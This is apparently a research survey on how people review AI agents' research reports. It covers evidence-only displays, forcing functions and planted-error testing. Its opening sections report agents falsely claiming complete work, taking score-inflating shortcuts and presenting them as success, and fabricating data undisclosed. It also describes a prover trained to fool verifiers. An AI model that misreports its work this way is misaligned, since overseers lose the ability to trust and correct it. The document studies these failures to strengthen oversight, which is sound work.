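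Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

Claude Opus 5, from the family of models that Greenblatt had used, misled readers in 59% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had rates between 90% and 96%. These results suggest the opposite of what some people had told Greenblatt, which was that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less than Anthropic's did.

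Agents can also disclose what they did but present it misleadingly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts that would inflate their scores. Agents took a shortcut in 681 runs, and in 291 of these (43%) they described it in their own text but presented it as a successful strategy. A careful reader might notice the problem, much as Greenblatt could have found the cheating by reading the agent's summary closely.

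Lee and colleagues' benchmark also shows signs of improvement, since some papers by Claude Opus 5.5 passed the integrity check and none by the older Opus 4.8 did. But a newer agent may do better on a fixed set of tasks because they are easier for it, whereas Greenblatt's forecast concerns tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. None of these benchmarks compares agents with different training, so they can't show whether poor rewards are the cause.

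### Training for accounts that are easy to check

If poor rewards make reports misleading, better rewards might make them more accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check.

Researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. It solved more problems, but its solutions became long and strange. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. Rewarding only correctness can therefore produce explanations that people struggle to check, even if it gives the model no reason to mislead them.

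The researchers then trained a large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller one, the *verifier*, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. On each problem, they instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then trained a new verifier on the sneaky prover's solutions and repeated the process.

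Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for them to judge, although this comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a prover only for convincing a verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. Against the smaller verifiers from early rounds, the prover learned to win approval while getting fewer than 20% of the problems right. Later verifiers took longer to fool. This clearly shows that training can produce wrong answers that exploit an evaluator's weaknesses, though the evaluator was a small model and not a person.

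The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. To reduce it, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. For research agents, a separate model would write the report. It would have to describe the first model's work faithfully, which many current reports fail to do.

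The training also needs problems with known answers, and open research questions have none. It worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power, but it became unstable at 1/10,000 and produced hard-to-check solutions when the two were equal. A math solution also contains most of what a reader needs to check it, while a clear, well-written account of an experiment can still describe a run that never happened.

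### Training models to admit problems

Another approach is to reward a model separately for doing its work well and for telling the truth about it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said honestly whether the answer was true. They then gave the model longer tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking flights on only one airline despite much higher prices.

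When the researchers asked about hidden objectives afterwards, the trained model almost always admitted having one (F1 score 0.98), while the original model never did. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases. But the trained model still pursued the hidden objectives about as often as it had before training.

The objective was also written in the model's instructions, which made it easy to report. An agent that has copied a number from the wrong run without detecting the error can't report it, even if it answers honestly. Honest answers are more useful when the agent has the relevant information but leaves it out of the report. Greenblatt's agents usually said that work was unfinished when he asked directly, so a reviewer can sometimes learn a lot by asking one question.

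*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer, whether or not a reviewer asks for one. OpenAI rewarded the confession's honesty separately from performance on the task, so a model that admitted a shortcut kept the reward it had earned by taking it. According to the paper, the confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. The paper's own method trains an add-on to the model to report honestly and switches it off during the main task, so this training can't change how the model does the task.

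Someone still has to judge whether a confession is honest. If the judge doesn't notice that the model left out a problem, training rewards the omission, just as it rewards an error that a reviewer misses. Developers can reduce this risk by training on statements they can check against a record. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes a task on reporting test results honestly, in which the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement, and the violation shows up only in the record of the agent's work. Such a record can show whether an agent ran a test, but someone must still judge whether the test supports the agent's conclusion.

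## Showing reviewers the evidence and withholding the verdict

Reviewers can rarely change how developers train an agent, but they can choose which parts of its output to read. One option is *evidence-only assistance*, in which an AI gathers sources or data but withholds its own reasoning and verdict. A reviewer of the quantum kernel run, for example, might get the plan, the launcher and the table of results without the closing message that no experiments were outstanding. If agents' reports mislead people mainly through their stated conclusions, reviewers who see only the evidence should accept fewer flawed results and still recognize the sound ones.

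### Ten versions of an AI fact-checker

The most thorough test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labeled each of the 1,918 sentences, and the study treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

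The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes the most relevant passages, explains whether they support each claim, and rates the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common rating as its verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

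The main experiment compares ten separate groups of raters on these 280 sentences, with about 72 people in each group. One group worked without the AI's help. Eight saw some or all of its output, such as the search results alone, the search results with the selected quotations, the verdict alone, or everything. The tenth saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All raters could also search the web themselves.

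Only one form of help produced a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but only 67.3% fits the paper's other figures.)

| Shown to raters | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Discrimination, *d′* | Acceptance threshold, *c* |
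|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395 ≈ 45. In the last two columns, "accepting" means reaching the same verdict as the AI, even if the rater never saw the AI's verdict.

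The quotations alone helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped a little more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, raters did much worse than people with no help. In the bell-curve model, the quotations mostly improved discrimination, while the reasoning and verdict mostly made raters more lenient.

The raters saw a warning that the AI's output could be misleading, and a label on each verdict marked it as possibly incorrect. These reminders did not stop them from following wrong advice, just as the word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's flight simulations.

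The evidence that verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. When the AI was wrong, the drop in accuracy among raters who saw its reasoning and verdict was far too large to attribute to chance. The benefit of the quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If no form of help had worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have had a p-value that low about 19% of the time. Overall, raters who saw only the quotations were not significantly more accurate than raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict.

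Three of the conditions were repeated with a bonus that doubled raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. This gave weaker evidence that the quotations helped. Raters who saw the quotations were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for raters without help, and the difference was not significant. The bonus also did not stop wrong verdicts from misleading raters, whereas the larger reward in the maze experiments had made people more careful.

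### Two opposed arguments

Raters who saw two opposed outputs did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not benefit from it. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided group, and how they compared with that group did not depend on whether the AI was right.

One explanation is that the two verdicts cancelled each other out. A single verdict pulls raters toward the AI's answer, which helps them when the answer is right and hurts them when it is wrong. If so, raters shown two opposite verdicts could have benefited only by working out which argument was better, and this display contained about twice as much text as the next longest. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it. They also note that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

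Both outputs included search results and quotations. Raters who saw such material without the arguments did significantly better than raters who saw it inside them, so readers may lose the benefit of good evidence when it is presented within competing arguments. The two-sided explanations in the exam study seemed to work somewhat better, perhaps because its problems were easier to follow.

People can still rely too much on AI when it offers them several possible answers. A follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters saw a model's three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Others worked through a list of subtasks with the model's high-confidence answers already filled in. For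 each item, the study used the most common answer among three raters.

| | Right when the model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 36.7% or 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Three possible answers | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Subtasks with answers filled in | 21.8% | 64.5% |

(The unaided figure has two values because each form of help used a different model, and the two models made different mistakes.)

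Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The right answer was often on the screen. On lie-detection items where the model's first choice was wrong and one of its alternatives was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. People also recognized fewer unsafe plans. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the subtasks.

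Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause. They also did not test help that gave only evidence, so their results support withholding answers but don't show that giving evidence instead would have done better.

### Practised raters and better AI

Later, Jain and colleagues reran some of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at checking facts. On the 280 sentences, raters without help were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than raters with quotations had been before. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those without help.

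Practised raters may have learned to find good quotations for themselves, or the less able raters may have dropped out of the pool. Either way, gathering evidence for people is less useful when they can easily find it themselves. Research reviewers may still benefit, because even an expert can struggle to find the right file among hundreds. The harm from verdicts is more worrying for research, since it persisted among the people who were best at the task.

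The case for withholding the verdict also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right in a proportion *p* of cases, and raters' accuracy on its right and wrong answers stays as it was in the first table. Their overall accuracy is then

with quotations only: 0.79*p* + 0.64(1 − *p*)

with reasoning and verdict: 0.86*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*)

Raters do better without the verdict until the AI is right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, adopting the AI's verdict without asking a rater gives more correct answers than asking one under either condition. Showing one rater the verdict is therefore the best of the three options only between about 74% and 76%. If following a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, quotations alone remain better than the full output until the AI is right about 93% of the time. These figures are rough, because people's behavior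 would probably change with the AI's accuracy.

The researchers applied this reasoning by accepting the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and sending the rest to people. When several raters voted on each remaining sentence with quotations to help them, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided and 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the raters with quotations had more experience, and the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on. The method also requires a measure of the AI's confidence that is a good guide to its accuracy, and a research report's confident wording doesn't provide one.

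### Evidence beside an answer

Most AI products show their answers with links to sources next to them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement by having 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links.

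Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. This resembles the difference between verdicts and quotations in the fact-checking experiment, although here everyone saw the answer.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them on purpose, so something else about those three may have made people rely on them less. A contradiction within a report is still a useful warning, since reviewers can notice it without opening any files.

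*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a source link only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources helped partly because they looked credible, since Kim and colleagues had selected them for quality. Reviewers have no such assurance of quality when an agent chooses its own sources.

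Warren's team made the evidence much easier to reach. They gave 208 online participants eight claims to check, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty, and two short documents the AI had relied on. Participants could open the documents with a click in the same window. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

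| | Opened all the evidence | Used the AI's right verdicts | Used the AI's wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

Only three of the 208 people opened none of the evidence, so a convenient display can get people to look at it. But people who had an explanation opened substantially less of the evidence. This is one of the few direct measurements of whether an account of the evidence takes the place of reading it.

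Reading less didn't noticeably harm their decisions. The three groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, and *d′* was about 1.0 in each. The explanations referred to specific passages in the documents, which may have made them easy to check.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI's output successfully. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had access, leaving no group without it for comparison. The participants also had only two documents to read, which the instructions described as reasonably reliable.

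Some people judged the evidence by its appearance. One participant reported siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. An agent's result files are mostly numbers, so they may look convincing even when they come from a badly designed experiment. People who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less (correlation −0.29), which suggests that the people who most need the evidence may be the least likely to read it.

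### From web pages to research files

Research files contain information that a paper can easily leave out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine learning experiments and write them up. They invented a puzzle about sequences of colored shapes, so that no model could have seen it in training, and gave it to both systems.

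Both systems occasionally made up datasets or used only part of the data they had, without disclosing this in the paper. They also chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which inflates the reported result, much like choosing the best of many runs.

The researchers then measured how well an auditor could tell whether a project had flaws of this kind. From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, little better than chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, and its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives higher figures for this audit, 53.7% and 81.5%, and attributes them to a version dated 2026.

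The auditor was a language model that could read long logs without getting tired or running out of time, so people might gain much less from the same files. For example, the human reviewers of DiscoveryAgent's paper missed most of the planted errors even when they had its code.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any research that an AI produces on its own. Their results support this, since even the best auditor can't find a flaw that leaves no trace in what it reads. But they compare papers alone with papers plus evidence, so their results don't show whether a reviewer would do better with the evidence alone.

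### Tools that link claims to recorded actions

A reviewer could get more from a long log if a tool picked out the parts that matter. HANSEL, which Zhang and colleagues built for checking web agents, uses a language model to infer from the log which pages the agent's answer depended on. The tool then reopens those pages, repeats the agent's clicks to restore its searches and filters, and highlights the relevant passages. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, the user sees the wrong city in the search box and can correct it there.

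In 96 recorded tasks, agents took an average of 12 steps over five pages, and HANSEL displayed about two of those pages, leaving reviewers much less to read. When participants in the user study reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, though the tool did not clearly make them more accurate.

HANSEL also changed how people checked the agent's work. In trials that ended with the right answer, people without the tool sometimes began by doing the task themselves in a browser. People with the tool never did, and in half of these trials they finished without leaving the tool. This explains much of the time saved, but repeating the task independently can expose mistakes on pages that neither the agent nor the tool treated as relevant.

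The tool mostly selected relevant pages, but it missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and about 20% of those it selected were not relevant. The annotators also rejected 16% of the highlighted passages. In some cases the language model had presented its own reasoning as text from the page, so a display meant to show evidence contained some of the model's own account.

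*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by assembling the evidence without a language model. A program groups each request in an agent's log with the actions that followed and the agent's response, then sorts the groups by task. Each item links to its place in the original log. An AI monitor reads the result and lists decisions the user should check.

They tested the program with a benchmark called AgentMonBench. For one part, they altered five behaviors in each of 100 software projects so that the existing tests still passed. For example, a change might make an evaluation program accept similar answers instead of only exact matches, which would change the meaning of every score.

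With the program's help, the average score across eight monitors rose from 0.41 to 0.56 for locating the altered code, but only from 0.41 to 0.44 for understanding what had changed. Someone still has to recognize what is wrong after finding the right place in the record. In another part of the benchmark, the monitors had to flag decisions that real users later objected to. They cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 56% of cases with the program and 51% without it.

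All eight monitors were language models, so AgentMonBench has no results for human users. Sun and colleagues also added their program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex had tested its connection to an online service using only a saved response, never the live service. It disclosed this with the program but not without it. These five selected cases show that the approach can work, but not how often it would.

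### Who chooses the evidence

In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, every form of help made raters slower than working alone. Search results without selected quotations took the longest and did not improve accuracy. Much of the usefulness of evidence comes from selecting it, so a reviewer who gets an agent's entire output folder may spend hours on it for little benefit.

But whoever selects the evidence can influence the verdict. Warren and colleagues warn that quotations taken out of context could be highly persuasive, and that the missing context would be harder to notice in longer documents. The quotations in the Google DeepMind experiments at least came from websites that the AI had not written, whereas an agent writes much of its own evidence, including the programs that produce and check its results.

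Even accurate evidence can mislead if a tool looks only for what supports the claims the agent chose to report. In the quantum kernel run, such a tool would find a real results file that matched the agent's claim of 41 complete outputs.

A tool could instead start from the instructions and the plan, and look for an output from every experiment the agent had planned. HANSEL can already reveal some gaps of this kind. In one task, an agent had to find the closest wheelchair-accessible bar to a Philadelphia museum, and it answered from memory. HANSEL would have no page to display for that answer, so the user could see at once that nothing supported it. In the kernel run, a tool that worked from the plan would have found no results for four planned experiments.

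Reviewers would still need some explanation to understand the results. An agent could describe what each file contains and which experiment produced it, without giving its verdict. Reviewers could read the agent's conclusions after examining the results. The fact-checking experiments make this arrangement worth testing, but their raters only had to judge single sentences with a few quotations beside them.

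## Making reviewers commit, justify or slow down before accepting

A reviewer may examine the results and still accept an agent's conclusion without checking it against them. Medicine has a similar problem with hasty diagnoses, so doctors may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Such a step is called a *cognitive forcing function* because it interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person reason before acting on it.

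Such a step could improve reviewers' discrimination or just raise their acceptance threshold. Experiments have found both.

### Deciding first, waiting, or asking for the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each of an AI's explanations and instead form a general opinion of how competent it is. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

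Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time with a forcing step. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of the time with a forcing step, compared with 49% for people working without the AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

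Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 56% without a forcing step to 57% with one. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, these averages imply that people accepted about 72% of its right answers without a forcing step and 67% with one. On that estimate, *d′*, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, but people also became stricter. If reviewers of research changed in the same way, they would make more correct decisions with a forcing step than without one as long as fewer than about 76% of the results were sound. If accepting a flawed result did five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the forcing step would reduce overall harm as long as fewer than about 94% were sound.

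The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex. They also tended to do best on questions the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system least. A company that chose its review software based on reviewers' preferences could therefore end up using the version with which they catch the fewest errors.

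Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the forcing steps mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition* (those who enjoy effortful thinking), but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people high and low in this trait improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively). Only those high in the trait improved significantly at also choosing the best replacement. They trusted and liked the forcing steps less than the immediate explanations, while the others rated both about the same.

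### A written reason for every decision

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked people to do more than pause. Students in a university data science course drafted a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flaws were an invented theory, an irrelevant data source, a misinterpretation of a possible result, and an unsuitable structure.

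The researchers assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do the same while writing a brief reason for each decision. One student in the second group did not finish.

| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Discrimination, *d′* | Acceptance threshold, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Choice and written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

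Students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, for all four kinds of flaw. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, but that difference could easily be chance. They were clearly better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, with little sign that they had become suspicious of everything.

Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did. Among those who had to choose item by item, 31% still accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who wrote reasons. Asking for approval at every stage in research software may therefore help little.

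Many of the students' reasons were weak. They accepted flawed suggestions as "worth adding" or because "it's reasonable". Only 14 mentioned that the invented theory was factually wrong, while 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Reviewers who reject results because they are unwelcome would probably reject true ones as well as false ones.

The students also had an advantage over research reviewers, because the suggestions were about proposals they had just written. Tao and colleagues suspect that writing down reasons mostly helps people who already know enough to spot the flaw, but they did not measure the students' knowledge.

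### Warnings and hidden answers

All of these students saw a note that AI-generated content can contain mistakes, but those who only made choices still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. The warnings in the flight simulations and the fact-checking experiment also failed.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report a more encouraging result. They recruited 400 people to answer two LSAT logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

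The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own. I calculated *d′* and *c* from the published rates.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination, *d′* | Acceptance threshold, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
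| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

The disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, while highlighting mainly made them stricter about accepting advice. Leaving out the answer may have done some of both. But each person answered only two LSAT questions, and the evidence for the disclaimer is weak (*p* = 0.04, with three interventions tested). The disclaimer also did not significantly improve people's use of advice about the jars.

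People were clearly stricter about the jars when the answer was hidden. The share who moved their estimate at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Their ability to tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice (discrimination) stayed at about 0.3. They also spent much longer on this version than on ordinary advice, so making reviewers take more time won't necessarily make them better judges.

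The group that saw ordinary advice also shows that deciding first has limits. Its members all recorded their own answers first, but still switched to wrong advice in more than half of the cases where it differed from theirs. Switching often did little harm, since only 36% of first answers across the experiment were right. The group also ignored right advice 34% of the time, so committing to an answer did not prevent underreliance either.

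### Doubt expressed in words

Instead of giving a general warning, an agent could express doubt about particular claims, so that reviewers know which ones to question. Readers respond to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those introduced by "I'm completely sure it's". Whether this helps reviewers depends on which claims the agent expresses doubt about.

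Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half of the time, and everyone could search the web. For one group, the AI hedged half of its answers in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These people were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time, about the same as the group that saw first-person hedges.

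The researchers placed the hedges without regard to whether the answers were right, so a hedge gave no information about which answers to reject. The group that saw first-person hedges accepted 48% of wrong answers when they were hedged and 56% when they were not. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 92%. People were therefore almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones with and without a hedge (*d′* of about 1.3), and the hedge mainly made them less willing to accept answers, right or wrong. If these shifts stayed the same, adding a hedge would lower people's accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

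But the hedges may also have made people more careful in general. The same group corrected 44% of the AI's unhedged wrong answers, while people who never saw a hedge corrected 33% of its wrong answers. The group that saw hedges also reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Kim and colleagues had not planned the analysis of right and wrong answers, so this explanation is tentative.

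*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether better-placed hedges help more by showing 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle. A human player, who could not see the AI's board, had told the AI which piece to place. Participants took the human player's role and decided whether to accept each move. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

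| Shown to participants | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination, *d′* | Acceptance threshold, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
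| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | +0.07 |

When hedges appeared only on wrong moves, people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers needed the answer key to place those hedges. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong. Choosing moves at random would have done almost as well, since 64% of all moves were wrong. These hedges made people about as strict as the perfectly placed ones did but gave them little help in telling right moves from wrong ones.

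The precise description helped even without a hedge, because it let people compare the piece the AI had placed with the one they had asked for. Similarly, naming the source of each number in a research report would probably help a reviewer more than writing "these results should be interpreted with caution".

Current models don't hedge selectively enough for reviewers to rely on hedges to find errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Among answers with no hedge, 40% were wrong. At these rates, a reviewer who checks only hedged claims would miss most of the errors.

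### Forcing steps for research review

None of these experiments used expert reviewers of agents' research, so the following steps are extrapolations.

A reviewer could read the question and the plan, then write down what the results should contain before reading the agent's conclusion. In the quantum kernel run, a reviewer who listed the eight planned experiments would have noticed that four had no results. If the reviewer had also written down how much lower the new kernel's exponent had to be, the agent's account of missing that goal might have been less persuasive.

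Asking reviewers to commit to a view before they read the AI's conclusion has only modest support. The closest tests are experimental conditions in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. Committing early could also make reviewers cling to a wrong guess and reject a surprising but sound result. That risk should be lower if reviewers write down what would count as support for the conclusion instead of predicting the outcome.

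Reviewers who examine the results first could also record a provisional verdict before reading the narrative. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing steps all delayed the AI's advice, but their participants were looking at a photograph of a meal rather than a folder of result files. Reading the results first would probably take longer than reading the report first, because the reviewer would have to work out what each file is for. But comparing the provisional and final verdicts would show how often the narrative changed the reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

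A third possibility is to ask reviewers for the strongest alternative explanation of the result. The closest evidence comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people received an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

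People who answered the "what if" question overlooked errors most often, and people who identified assumptions overlooked them least. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who had no question to answer. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the order reversed, and people who identified assumptions gave less accurate feedback than people who had no question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either question helps. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a forcing step by its popularity.

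Requiring written reasons has the best support of these options. A review form could discourage empty reasons by asking reviewers to name the file or row that supports each claim they accept. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it may not expose misattributed numbers.

Writing the reasons takes little time. Tao and colleagues' students, excluding those who accepted everything, took a median of 297 seconds to judge eight suggestions when they wrote reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. At that rate, 50 claims would take an extra 18 minutes. But finding the evidence behind those claims could take hours, and a reviewer without that time may write vague reasons.

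People may also get used to any of these steps. Each experiment lasted a single session, so none shows whether the benefit lasts over many reports. Some students were already repeating the same short reason for several suggestions. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In an agent's report, these might be the claims that would change whether someone releases a model or funds a project.

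## Measuring reviewers with planted errors and checking results independently

A written reason for every decision doesn't prove that a reviewer checked the agent's work. A reviewer can name a result file without opening it, and a record of approvals shows only who approved what and when. A *planted error* is a known flaw that someone adds to material under review to measure whether reviewers catch it. If a reviewer approves a report that contains one, the organization knows that the review failed, even if the reviewer gave a written reason for the approval.

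An organization can also depend less on reviewers' reading by testing the results directly, for example by running the code again.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports worldwide test their staff this way. Software called *threat image projection* adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray again with the planted image removed, so that the test can't hide a real weapon. European Union rules require more training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

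Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Scores needed about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. By the last half-year they needed 189, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and their scores barely differed.

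Screeners with better scores also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of catching an item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. Scores on the planted images therefore reflect a real skill but overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items.

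One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.
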